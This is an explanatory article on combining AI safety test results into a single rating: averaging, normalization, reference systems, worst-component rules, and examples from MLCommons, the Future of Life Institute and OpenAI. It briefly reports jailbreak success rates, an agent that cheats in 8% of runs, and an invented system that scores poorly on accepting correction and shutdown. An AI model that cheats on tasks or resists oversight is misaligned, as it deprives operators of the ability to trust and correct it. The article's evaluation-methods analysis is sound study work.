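# Combining AI safety evaluation results into one overall rating, and reporting what was not tested

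## What an overall safety rating is for

An AI safety scorecard is a table of test results for an AI system, arranged by kind of risk. One row might cover whether the system helps people break into computer networks, another whether it helps them make a biological weapon, and a third whether it lets its operators correct it or switch it off. Many scorecards also have a single grade, colour or number at the top that summarizes the rows. Developers, buyers, regulators and journalists want this overall rating for different reasons. There are several ways to calculate it, and two of them can rank the same two systems in opposite order using the same test results.

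### The parts of a scorecard

A dimension is one kind of risk or property that a scorecard rates separately. Its score or grade is called the component rating. The overall rating is the single grade, colour or number that represents all the dimensions together, and the aggregation rule is the stated procedure for producing it from the component ratings.

RiskRubric, a scorecard for AI models, is a simple example. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), the industry body behind it, says that in the original version, an evaluation engine attacks each model with automated adversarial prompts and gathers public information about it. The findings fall under six dimensions: transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. A formula (the aggregation rule) combines the indicators under these dimensions into a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F.

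The rule for combining results is sometimes hard to spot. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test prompts with a method for scoring the answers, that the nonprofit industry association MLCommons runs for chatbots. It covers 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm, privacy and hate. MLCommons bases each category's grade on the percentage of unsafe responses to that category's prompts, and the top-level grade on the percentage of unsafe responses to all the prompts together. A category with twice as many prompts therefore counts twice as much toward the top-level grade, even though nobody has to write down a weight for each hazard.

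### Rating a model and rating its developer

Published "AI safety" ratings differ in what they rate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine developers under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded each company domain by domain, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged their assessments. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0. Three companies got an F.

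That index includes benchmark scores for actual models in only one domain, Current Harms, which also has indicators on watermarking, user privacy and military use. Most of the other indicators cover company conduct, such as whether the company tests for dangerous capabilities, protects whistleblowers and publishes a safety framework. A company's benchmark results and its conduct do not always match. The Future of Life Institute says Alibaba Cloud's benchmark results were better than expected, yet the company has published no safety framework and its overall grade is a D-. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly cautions business readers that the scores do not certify how safely any individual model performs.

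Company ratings also depend on what the rater counts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates twelve companies on 65 criteria, but covers only the written frameworks in which developers set out how they will manage severe risks. Overall scores run from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Meta (21%) scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind (20%), whereas AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute also places Google DeepMind higher. Other raters include things like safety research and the documentation that developers release with their models, so some disagreement is to be expected. Anyone who quotes a company's safety score should name the rating it comes from.

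A buyer usually wants to know about the whole product, which includes standing instructions, tools and filters as well as the trained model. Any of these can change how the product behaves. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) therefore rates the deployable system with its prompts, tools, interfaces and guardrails. MLCommons similarly requires a developer who adds a new system prompt to a benchmarked system to present the modified system as untested.

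### Three uses that call for different rules

Statisticians have been building overall ratings for countries for decades. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) cites a review that found more than 160. It compares these ratings to mathematical models, which depend more on the builder's craft than on accepted scientific rules, and says that a rating is justified by how well it fits its intended purpose and by whether peers accept it. The purpose therefore has to be settled before choosing a rule for combining results. AI safety ratings have at least three possible purposes, and a rule that serves one well can serve another badly.

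A rating has the highest stakes when it is used to make a yes-or-no decision. Ghosh and colleagues say that nontechnical users consult a grade to decide whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use. A rule for this purpose needs a threshold for acceptable safety. That threshold should not depend on how the system compares with its rivals, because if every system on the market were dangerous, all of them should be rejected. One bad result may also be enough to reject a system, whatever its other results. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which covers software that reads financial documents, proposes a rule that also works well here: a composite score may rank systems that have met the essential requirements, but it should not determine whether they have met them.

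A ranking has to show differences between systems. A rule that gives nine systems the same grade may be correct, but it doesn't help anyone choose among them. In the Future of Life Institute's index, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all have an F, and only the underlying scores (0.65, 0.47 and 0.33) put them in order. A regulator who refuses anything below a C doesn't need those scores. Ranking first also doesn't mean a company's safety is adequate, since Anthropic ranks first in the index with only a C+.

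*Toward a safer future* (2026), by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, introduces the Safety Index, which combines five evaluations into a rating for choosing among models. The score is a weighted mean of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. If the score counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would rank first. Counting both rates is sensible when a customer is choosing a chatbot, but it would be an odd way to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, since answering harmless questions does nothing to reduce the damage from harmful answers.

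An overall rating can also serve as a summary for the public, who may look at it for five seconds and will not open the appendix. MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme with a coalition that includes KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. The programme includes a "risk label" that condenses benchmark results for decision-makers and non-specialists. The rule for a label has to be simple enough to explain. It should also stay the same from one edition to the next, because otherwise a change in the grade may reflect a change in the test. The Future of Life Institute carried over 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition, partly so that readers could follow each company over time.

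The worst danger with a label is that readers will think the tests cover everything its name suggests. The first version of the Artificial Analysis index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, in areas such as child safety, self-harm and weapons. It leaves out bias, manipulation, ideological preference and data privacy. Artificial Analysis says so in the launch article, but someone who sees only a model's place on a "Safety Index" will not know it. MLCommons tries to control the problem by requiring anyone who quotes an official top-level grade to give the language, the full name and version of the benchmark, the system, and the date they looked up the result. A sales brochure may still print a grade such as "Good" without those details.

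### One rating or a profile

The alternative to an overall rating is a profile, which lists the component ratings side by side without combining them. The debate over which to use predates AI safety ratings. The OECD handbook quotes Sharpe (2004), who distinguishes "aggregators" from "non-aggregators". Aggregators think that a single summary figure can capture something real, and that it attracts press attention and therefore the attention of policymakers. Non-aggregators prefer to publish only a good set of indicators, mainly because they regard the weights used to combine them as arbitrary.

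Ghosh and colleagues make a single top-level grade an explicit goal of the MLCommons benchmark. It is meant for people who face a yes-or-no question and lack the technical background to work through 12 hazard categories. This goal is more defensible than critics tend to allow, because anyone making a single decision from many grades has to combine them somehow. A procurement officer given only the dozen hazard grades will probably use a rule that nobody wrote down and that changes from one purchase to the next. When MLCommons publishes the rule, anyone can inspect it and object to it.

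Raza and colleagues, at the Vector Institute in Toronto, argue against a single score. They place a system in a band from 0 to 4 on each of eight dimensions (capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency) and report the eight bands separately. They worry that capability benchmarks could dominate a single score, so that a very capable system with weak safety would look fine. As stated, this argument does not apply to AILuminate, which does not rate capability. But a strong result on privacy can mask a weak result on weapons in the same way, if the rule for combining results allows it.

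Another objection is that the total may not measure any one thing. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) reports a statistical audit of HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests for testing whether a model refuses. If refusal were one underlying trait, models' results across the items should fit a single dimension, and they did not. Statistical models with three and seven dimensions predicted the responses about equally well, so the audit rejects a single trait but does not establish how many there are. Two AI models with the same score can therefore have quite different weak spots. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging the advice that language models give to operators of industrial plant, describes how two configurations with equal scores could differ in ways that matter a great deal to an operator. One may be badly calibrated when its evidence is poor, while the other only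 tends to pick a less useful but still acceptable option.

The audit covers one benchmark and the current pool of models. It rules out reading the score as a measure of a trait called "harmful refusal", but it does not show that the items should never be added up. The OECD handbook recommends composites for concepts with many dimensions, such as competitiveness, that no single indicator can capture. It also warns that composites can disguise serious failings in some dimensions, and that they lead to bad policy when their builders ignore whatever is difficult to measure. Both warnings apply to AI, because the risks that worry people most are often the hardest to test.

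The sharpest disagreement with MLCommons is over using a single score to make the yes-or-no decision to deploy. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) argues that a composite score is not currently a defensible basis for that decision. The paper studies scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and turns it into a product, and proposes a scorecard laid out as a grid. The rows are safety dimensions, the columns are ways of deploying the model, and each cell holds a safety rate. One pooled number would hide cases where a model behaves well in one setup and badly in another.

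MLCommons' own paper partly supports this position. Ghosh and colleagues report that the error band around a result can span several grades, that the benchmark tests only single exchanges, and that an expert attacker would get a much higher rate of unsafe responses. Most of the grades also compare a system with a reference system, so "Good" means about as safe as the reference, which may not be safe enough. The grade still has some value, but these limits make it a weak basis for the decision it is meant to support, at least when the decision-maker relies on it alone.

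Profiles have drawbacks too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes safety results from 17 benchmarks in 78 model reports. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, a single jailbreak attempt (a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards) has a 5.7% chance of success when the attacker wants help with chemical weapons and a 6.2% chance for biological weapons. When the same model works as an agent on ordinary tasks, it cheats in 8.0% of runs. These figures are useful to an expert, but a hospital administrator has no obvious way to know whether 6.2% is high, or whether it matters more than the 8.0%.

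In practice, the two camps differ less than their slogans suggest. MLCommons publishes a grade for each hazard alongside its overall grade. Raza and colleagues allow a weighted summary for a specific decision, provided that the evaluators declare the weights before scoring, record them, and justify them for the intended use. They refuse to supply default weights because the right weights depend on context. The main disagreement seems to be whether a publisher can choose one aggregation rule for readers who will use the system in different ways.

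### Systems M and N

Two invented systems illustrate the choice. Each system gets a score from 0 to 100 on each dimension, and higher is always safer, so an 85 for cyber misuse means the system gives attackers little help. Scores below 50 are Red, those from 50 to below 75 are Amber, and those of 75 or more are Green.

| Dimension | System M | System N |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 85 (Green) | 75 (Green) |
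| Biological and chemical misuse | 90 (Green) | 75 (Green) |
| Harmful-content refusal | 95 (Green) | 75 (Green) |
| Privacy | 80 (Green) | 75 (Green) |
| Acceptance of human oversight | 40 (Red) | 70 (Amber) |
| Manipulation | not tested | 75 (Green) |

Acceptance of human oversight covers whether the system lets people monitor, correct and stop it. Manipulation covers whether it steers people's beliefs or choices by underhand means. Nobody has tested System M for manipulation, so it has no score there, which is different from a zero or a pass.

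System M does better than N on each of the first four dimensions, and much better on harmful content, but it has the only Red in the table. System N has no Red and no gaps, but its Greens are all exactly on the boundary, so a slightly harsher test would turn them Amber. Which system is safer depends on the use. A company that wants a chatbot to answer questions about parcel deliveries might reasonably prefer M. A company that plans to leave an agent running overnight with access to its servers would look at the 40 first.

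## Listing the dimensions and putting results on one scale

Readers can see the gap in System M's results only because the table has a row for manipulation. If M's developer had drawn up the table after testing, it could have left that row out, and M would have had results for five of five dimensions instead of five of six. The publisher of a scorecard should therefore set the list of dimensions before testing starts, and include dimensions that no available test covers.

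### Fixing the list

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) lists 13 hazard categories, so readers can see that the draft benchmark tested only seven of them: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, and hate. The other six (specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property, elections, defamation and sexual content) had no tests yet.

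A rule for what goes on the list also helps, because without one a publisher can quietly leave out awkward dimensions. Vidgen and colleagues gave priority to hazards that involve something countries widely recognize as illegal, pose a heightened risk to society, or pose a heightened risk to individuals. All three conditions concern harm from a chatbot's answers, so a scorecard that also covers resistance to human oversight would need a broader rule.

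Version 1.0 has 12 categories, because elections became part of specialized advice. Ghosh and colleagues also list hazards that it leaves out, including bias, inaccurate medical advice, and environmental impact, which they consider untestable. Each dimension needs a definition as well as a name. Under "specialized advice", for example, the benchmark checks whether an answer about medicine, law, finance or voting carries a disclaimer, not whether the answer is true. A chatbot could pass while recommending the wrong dose of a drug, as long as it told the user to consult a doctor.

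The list should specify users as well as harms. Version 1.0 simulates naive users and users who know a few tricks, but no expert attackers, which is a big omission. Ghosh and colleagues describe an exploratory study in which the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of optimization. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from the university's institute for human-centred AI, notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate under standard use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks. It also cites studies in which training a model to improve on one dimension, such as privacy or fairness, consistently made others worse. A developer could therefore improve a listed dimension while making an unlisted one worse.

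Some dimensions will not apply to every product. Ghosh and colleagues treat sexual content and specialized advice as "contextual" hazards, which a publisher may leave out for applications where they do no harm. That choice should also be made before testing, because otherwise a developer could declare a hazard irrelevant after seeing a bad result. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, a developer must run the whole benchmark to get an official AILuminate score.

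### Four ways to reach a common scale

Raw results come in different units. One test might count harmful answers per thousand prompts, and another might count the hacking tasks a model completes. Before combining them, the publisher has to make higher scores mean the same thing on every test (here, safer) and convert the results to a common scale, which statisticians call normalization. The MLCommons working group considered dozens of proposals for turning percentages into grades, which Vidgen and colleagues group into absolute cutoffs, ranks, and comparison with a reference model. Min-max scaling is another common method.

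An absolute cutoff is a threshold that the publisher sets in advance. The colour bands for Systems M and N work this way. In an example from Vidgen and colleagues, a system is "High risk" if at least 25% of its responses are unsafe and "Low risk" if at most 0.1% are. Absolute cutoffs are easy to understand, and they suit yes-or-no decisions because a system's grade does not depend on its competitors. However, they are hard to justify because there is little evidence about how much harm follows from a given rate of unsafe responses.

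With ranking, the publisher doesn't have to choose thresholds for harm. It might call the top 10% of systems low risk and the bottom half high risk. But then a safe system can get a bad grade because others are even safer, and the grade depends on which other systems the publisher tested. Ranks also leave out the size of the differences between systems. If system M beats N by 20 points on harmful-content refusal and by 5 on privacy, M ranks first and N second on both.

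Min-max scaling keeps the relative distances within each dimension. It sets the lowest score in the group to 0 and the highest to 100, and places every other score *x* between them:

scaled score = 100 × (*x* − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

This is useful when scores bunch together and the publisher wants to spread them out. But the endpoints depend on which systems are in the group. With only M and N in the group, M's 5-point lead on privacy and N's 30-point lead on acceptance of human oversight both become 100-point leads. If a third system joins with a privacy score of 25, N's scaled privacy score rises from 0 to 91, although N has not changed. The publisher can prevent this by fixing the endpoints in advance, for example at 0% and 100% unsafe responses. But if nearly every system has an unsafe rate below 5%, nearly all the scores will fall in the top five points of the scale.

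The remaining method divides a system's result by that of a reference system. If 25% of a system's responses are unsafe and 20% of the reference's are, the ratio is 1.25. This ties the standard to a level of safety that some developer has reached, and it lets the cutoffs vary from hazard to hazard. However, every grade then depends on which reference system is chosen.

### How AILuminate turns violations into grades

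AILuminate v1.0 combines an absolute cutoff for its top grade with a reference system for the rest. The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. Ghosh and colleagues define two quantities:

S = (unsafe responses / all responses) × 100%

S* = S of the tested system / S of the reference system

The same thresholds apply to the overall grade and each hazard grade. The table shows what they mean for the overall grade with two invented reference systems, one with 1% unsafe responses and the other with 0.5%.

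| Grade | Threshold | Unsafe responses out of 12,000, reference at 1% | Unsafe responses out of 12,000, reference at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S of 0.1% or less | 0–12 | 0–12 |
| Very Good | S* of 0.5 or less | 13–60 | 13–30 |
| Good | S* above 0.5 and below 1.5 | 61–179 | 31–89 |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 to below 3 | 180–359 | 90–179 |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more | 360 or more | 180 or more |

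A system with 100 unsafe responses drops from Good to Fair when the reference improves, even though its own answers are the same. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and raise the general standard. That is a reasonable way to push developers, but it makes it hard for a buyer to compare this year's grade with last year's. S does not change with the reference, so a scorecard should print S and the benchmark version next to the grade. MLCommons' FAQ calls Good the "minimum acceptable level of safety" given the state of the art, although nobody chose the reference systems for being acceptably safe.

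Ratings also depend on how the reference is defined. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, meaning those with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and relatively open weights. It then uses the worse of their two scores, both overall and for each hazard. MLCommons' results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, rates Google's small open model Gemma 2 9b Very Good, which means its rate of unsafe responses is at most half the reference's. Gemma must therefore be the better of the two systems. If MLCommons had used the better score instead, Gemma would have been the reference and received a Good, and a system level with the current reference would have dropped from Good to Fair or worse.

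The paper is also slightly inconsistent about the threshold for Excellent, the top grade. Its table includes an S of exactly 0.1%, but the accompanying text requires less than 0.1%. A system that gives one unsafe response in 1,000 for a single hazard would therefore be rated Excellent under the table but not under the text.

In June 2026 MLCommons still described its safety benchmark as v1.0, with the same five grades and essentially the same thresholds. Its FAQ, however, refers to v1.1. That update added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025).

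### Averaging grades

Grades such as Poor, Fair and Good form an ordinal scale, which gives only an order. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps also represent equal differences, so an average makes sense. Averaging ordinal grades requires converting them to numbers first, and the usual choice (1, 2, 3 and so on) assumes that all the steps are the same size.

Averaging colours instead of scores reverses the order of systems M and N. On the five dimensions where both have results, M's scores average 78 and N's average 74. If Red counts as 0, Amber as 1 and Green as 2, M averages 1.6 and N averages 1.8. Converting scores to colours removes M's large leads within Green but still counts its Red result. Neither average is the true one. If the boundary at 50 marks a real change in danger, the colours may be the better guide, but the publisher would have to argue for that.

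AILuminate's grades have unequal steps. Good covers ratios from 0.5 to 1.5, Fair covers 1.5 to 3, and Poor has no upper limit. Letter grades have the same problem. In the Future of Life Institute's index, OpenAI has 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, as eWeek reports. If these scores are averages of letter grades, the meaning of the 0.27 difference depends on the assumption that going from a D to a C improves safety as much as going from a B to an A. One way to check whether the ranking holds without that assumption is to recalculate the averages with different step sizes.

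### Equal numbers and unequal harm

Two dimensions can have the same score on a common scale even when their failures differ in severity. System N scores 75 for privacy and 75 for biological and chemical misuse, but a privacy failure could expose someone's address, while a misuse failure could help someone make a nerve agent. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish hazards, which are possible sources of harm, from risk, which combines the probability of an event with its severity. The rate of unsafe responses to a fixed set of prompts does not measure how often real users ask such questions or how much damage the answers do.

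Comparison with a reference system does not solve this. In the draft version, the reference model's unsafe rate was 0.3% for indiscriminate weapons and 3.0% for sex-related crimes. A system with a 1.5% unsafe rate on both would get the second-best grade for sex-related crimes, at half the reference rate, and the worst grade for weapons, at five times the reference rate. A stricter standard for weapons seems right, but it came about by accident. The reference rate was 0.9% for child sexual exploitation and 0.5% for violent crimes, so the benchmark is more lenient on child sexual exploitation than on violent crimes, even though Vidgen and colleagues single out the creation of child abuse material as an extremely high risk. A publisher who wants the same colour to mean similar danger on every row has to set each row's cutoffs by the consequences of failure.

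### Checking that a dimension measures one thing

A row in a scorecard may be an average of different behaviours. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (the HarmBench audit) tested this using results from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard. Four of its datasets could plausibly measure a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of them, models passed between 92% and 94% of items on average, which was too little variation to study. That left only HarmBench, which had a pass rate of 67%.

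The audit used responses from 81 AI models to 398 HarmBench prompts. Two other language models had judged each response on a five-point scale, and the audit counted a response as a pass only if both gave it full marks. It then applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability, each prompt's difficulty, and how sharply each prompt separates strong models from weak ones. The method uses these estimates to predict which prompts a model will pass.

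Statistical models that gave each AI model several abilities predicted the results better than those that gave it only one. The audit fitted each statistical model to 80% of the responses and tested its predictions on the other 20%, repeating this five times with different splits. The best version with one ability had an average prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) of 0.322. A version with separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and copyright requests had an error of 0.258, and its error was lower in all five splits.

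The 100 copyright items ask a model to reproduce protected text. Performance on them correlated at only 0.45 with performance on direct requests and 0.60 with performance on embedded ones, while those two correlated with each other at 0.79. This is probably because reproducing a song lyric depends mostly on whether the model memorized it in training, which has little to do with whether it declines to explain how to make a bomb. Copyright makes up a quarter of the items, so a model that fails every copyright item and passes everything else scores 75%, the same as a model that passes every copyright item but complies with 100 dangerous requests.

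When the audit removed the copyright items, two abilities still predicted better than one in every split, with errors of 0.278 and 0.293 respectively, so copyright does not explain all of the separation. But the gap was much smaller than with those items included, and the audit does not claim that it establishes two distinct traits. For a scorecard, the evidence strongly supports giving copyright its own row and only weakly supports splitting direct requests from embedded ones.

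Mixing behaviours can also distort comparisons between developers. When the audit matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on overall refusal ability, the two groups still differed on 13 prompts. When it matched them within each of the three types of request, they differed on only one. The apparent differences may therefore come largely from mixing behaviours, although the audit could not rule out real differences between the developers. Its other limits are that models from the same developer are not independent, and that it used HELM's judges rather than HarmBench's original scoring method.

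### Counting one weakness twice

Splitting dimensions too finely causes the opposite problem, because a split dimension counts more than once in the average. Suppose a publisher divides acceptance of human oversight into "accepts correction" and "accepts shutdown", and each system gets its old score on both. M's 40 now counts twice, so its average falls from 78 to 71.7. N's average falls only from 74 to 73.3, so N overtakes M. If the publisher splits harmful-content refusal instead, M's average rises to 80.8. Since the choice of dimensions can change the ranking even when the systems stay the same, developers have a reason to lobby over the list, and publishers have another reason to settle it early.

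Overlap can also be less obvious. If a scorecard has a row for jailbreak resistance and also uses jailbreaks in its tests for cyber and biological misuse, one weak safeguard will lower the scores in all three rows. In the HarmBench audit, scores in the harm domains other than copyright mostly correlated with one another at about 0.65 to 0.85. Seven rows therefore provide less information than seven independent rows would, although they are not duplicates, because a model could still fail badly in just one domain.

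AILuminate avoids counting a response twice by assigning it to the hazard of the prompt that produced it, but this puts some violations under the wrong hazard. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a defamation prompt that produces a response containing no defamation but helping with a non-violent crime, which the benchmark counts under defamation. A response endorsing violence against a particular race would fit both hate and violent crimes, but counts under only one. MLCommons may later classify violations by the content of the response. If it allows several labels per response, it will need to count each response only once in the overall grade.

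### Error bands

A grade also looks more certain than the measurement behind it. AILuminate's results vary with the choice of prompts, randomness in the system's answers, and mistakes by the evaluator, the group of AI models that labels each answer safe or unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues think evaluator mistakes are the largest source of error. They calculate an upper and a lower bound for each score from the rates at which the evaluator passes unsafe answers and flags safe ones. The band between these bounds can span several grades, and it gets wider as a system gets worse.

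The draft benchmark shows how large these mistakes can be. It used a single automated filter, LlamaGuard. Vidgen and colleagues had human annotators check 1,320 of LlamaGuard's decisions. The annotators agreed that 358 of the 660 responses it had flagged as unsafe were unsafe, and they also judged 88 of the 660 it had passed to be unsafe. If those error rates held for all 560,170 responses, about 15% would have been unsafe, compared with the 4.8% that LlamaGuard flagged. This estimate is rough because the checked sample was not random, but errors of this size would be much larger than a threshold of 0.1%.

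For version 1.0, MLCommons built a new evaluator designed to let few unsafe answers through, and as a result it wrongly flags many safe ones. Ghosh and colleagues are only partly right to argue that this has much less effect on the grades because the reference system's score has the same bias. An equal rate of false alarms still moves every system's ratio to the reference closer to 1. Suppose the evaluator catches every unsafe answer but also flags 1% of safe ones, and the reference's true rate of unsafe answers is 1%. A system with a true rate of 0.5% should get a ratio of 0.5 and a grade of Very Good, but the measured rates are about 1.5% and 2%, so its ratio is 0.75 and its grade is Good. A system with a true rate of 4% should get a Poor, but its measured ratio is about 2.5, which is Fair.

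Small counts of unsafe responses also make hazard grades uncertain. Ten unsafe responses out of 1,000 give an S of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With the reference fixed at 1%, that interval covers the whole Good range and extends into Fair, even without accounting for evaluator mistakes.

A publisher should print the range of possible grades whenever a score's margin of error crosses a threshold, and anyone making a yes-or-no decision should look at the worst grade in that range. An error of three points either way would change none of System M's colours, but System N's Green scores are exactly on the boundary.

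## Taking the worst component as the overall rating

The simplest way to stop good results from hiding a bad one is to make the bad one the overall rating. This is the worst-component rule. If higher scores are safer, and a system's component scores are *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, then

overall score = min(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ)

On a scale where higher numbers mean more risk, the publisher takes the maximum instead.

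System N's lowest score is 70, for acceptance of human oversight, so N is Amber overall. System M scored 40 on the same dimension. M's missing manipulation result could lower its overall score but not raise it, so M is Red overall, with a score of at most 40. On the five dimensions where both systems have results, M has the higher average (78 to 74), so averaging those scores would rank M above N, while taking the worst component ranks it below.

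The worst-component rule needs no weights. It also works directly on colours and letter grades, because finding the worst grade only requires the grades to be ranked. Splitting a dimension in two doesn't change the rating if both halves get the old score, whereas the same split put N ahead of M on the average. But the rule needs cutoffs that are comparable across dimensions. If Red on privacy is much less dangerous than Red on biological misuse, a mild privacy problem can decide the rating.

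### When one bad result should decide

The rule fits when weakness in any one dimension can cause severe harm and strength in the others does not reduce that harm. M's score of 95 for refusing harmful content does not help an operator shut M down. A company deciding whether to run M unattended on its servers should therefore go by M's lowest score, 40.

The worst-component rule fits less well when a dimension covers minor harms, such as an answer about tax that lacks a disclaimer. It also leaves out strengths that can sometimes compensate for weaknesses. For example, a system that readily accepts correction and shutdown gives its operators a chance to limit the damage from its other failures, but a high oversight score does not raise the overall rating when another score is low.

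### The lowest grade in MLCommons' draft benchmark

MLCommons used the rule in version 0.5 of its benchmark, the draft that tested seven hazards. Each system got one of five grades on each hazard, from Low risk to High risk. Vidgen and colleagues considered using a system's most frequent, best or worst grade as its overall grade, and chose the worst to reduce the chance of overstating safety.

Of the 13 systems tested, five were High risk overall, four were Moderate and four were Moderate-Low. Three of the five High-risk systems were High risk on every hazard, while the other two did better on at least one but got the same overall grade. The overall grade is enough for a buyer who rejects anything High risk, but a researcher who wants to know which systems are improving also needs the grade for each hazard.

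The cutoffs also gave some hazards more influence than others. A system was High risk on a hazard if its rate of unsafe responses was at least four times the reference model's. Because the reference rate for indiscriminate weapons was low, 28 flagged responses to 2,290 prompts were enough to make a system High risk overall. For sex-related crimes, it took 246 flagged responses to 2,050 prompts. The draft's automated filter was wrong often enough that 28 flagged responses are a weak basis for grading an entire system.

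Three of the 13 systems could not be rated High risk because they were the candidate reference models. For each hazard, MLCommons used the worst of the three as the reference, so none of them could do worse than the reference and get a grade below Moderate. All five High-risk grades therefore went to the other ten systems.

Vidgen and colleagues warned against using the draft to judge real systems, and did not name the systems they tested. Version 1.0 dropped the worst-grade rule and pooled the responses instead.

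### OpenAI's highest-category rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out how the company would track catastrophic risks from its models. The four risk categories were cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI rated each category low, medium, high or critical, both before and after adding safeguards. The sample scorecard also had a row for "unknown unknowns", but none for an overall rating.

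OpenAI applied the worst-component rule by committing to act when any one category became more severe, without waiting for the others. It reasoned that this would err on the side of safety because capabilities in different domains improve at different speeds. OpenAI could not deploy a model that was rated high in any category after safeguards, or continue developing one that was rated critical.

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the model's safety document, states that the highest risk in any category determines the overall risk. GPT-4o was rated low in three categories and borderline medium in persuasion, so its overall rating was medium.

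The persuasion result was mixed. OpenAI measured how far GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations shifted people's opinions on political topics, compared with professional human-written articles. The AI material was not more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of 12 comparisons. That is weak evidence that GPT-4o was more persuasive than people, since two equally persuasive sources would each come out ahead in about six. However, under the 2023 framework, a medium rating required only content about as persuasive as typical human writing, so the rating was reasonable. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice low risk. In a study with more than 3,800 participants, its audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human clips did, and its conversations 65% as much as human conversations.

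A reader who saw only the overall "medium" rating would learn little about GPT-4o's results in the other risk categories. The model solved 1% of the professional-level hacking challenges in OpenAI's tests, and it completed none of the full tasks testing whether it could copy itself and operate independently. The overall rating also did not affect the release, because OpenAI's rules allowed the company to deploy a medium-risk model.

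OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) replaced the scorecard with two documents. A Capabilities Report assesses whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and a Safeguards Report describes the protections and how OpenAI checked them. The framework kept only two levels, High and Critical, and three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework, to be handled through measures such as limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. If the 2024 scorecard had left out persuasion, GPT-4o's overall rating would have been low with the same test results.

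OpenAI now publishes ratings by category. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements, has separate three-tier scales for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control. The framework's approach to harmful manipulation is still exploratory. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document in May, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. In September, OpenAI designated its Astra model Critical in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, the first time it had given any model that level. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the categories may change again.

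A single bad category still had consequences after the overall label was dropped. Astra's Critical rating requires stronger safeguards whatever its level in the other categories. Separate ratings also show which safeguards to build when different dangers need different ones, which a single "High" would not. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 version, notes that a High rating in biology and chemistry triggers security controls and, before external deployment, safeguards against misuse. Only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

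### Endangered species and medical evidence

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) has used a similar rule for its Red List for decades. The list's three categories for threatened species are Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered. Assessors check a species against five criteria, which cover population decline, geographic range, small and declining populations, very small populations, and calculated extinction risk. They then place the species in the highest threat category it meets under any criterion.

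A species with 100,000 mature individuals left can therefore be Critically Endangered, for example if its population has fallen by at least 80% over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, and the cause may still be operating. A species with 40 mature individuals can be Critically Endangered even if its numbers are stable, because it has fewer than 50. Assessors don't average the first species' large population with its steep decline. They also don't need data for every criterion, but a species with too little information for any assessment is listed as Data Deficient.

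All five Red List criteria are signs of extinction risk, so one reliable sign is enough to establish the danger. But the rows of an AI scorecard usually describe different harms, and a Red for privacy is no evidence about biological misuse. Using the worst component as the overall rating is therefore justified only if each harm would be serious enough to determine that rating on its own.

Two other Red List practices would work well for AI scorecards. Assessors publish the criteria that put a species in its category, so readers can see whether the reason was a decline or a small range. An AI scorecard could print "Red (human oversight)" instead of "Red". The IUCN also moves species to a higher threat category without delay, but normally moves them down only after they have failed to meet the higher category's criteria for five years. A scorecard's publisher could similarly require several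 good results in a row before raising a rating that one bad result had lowered.

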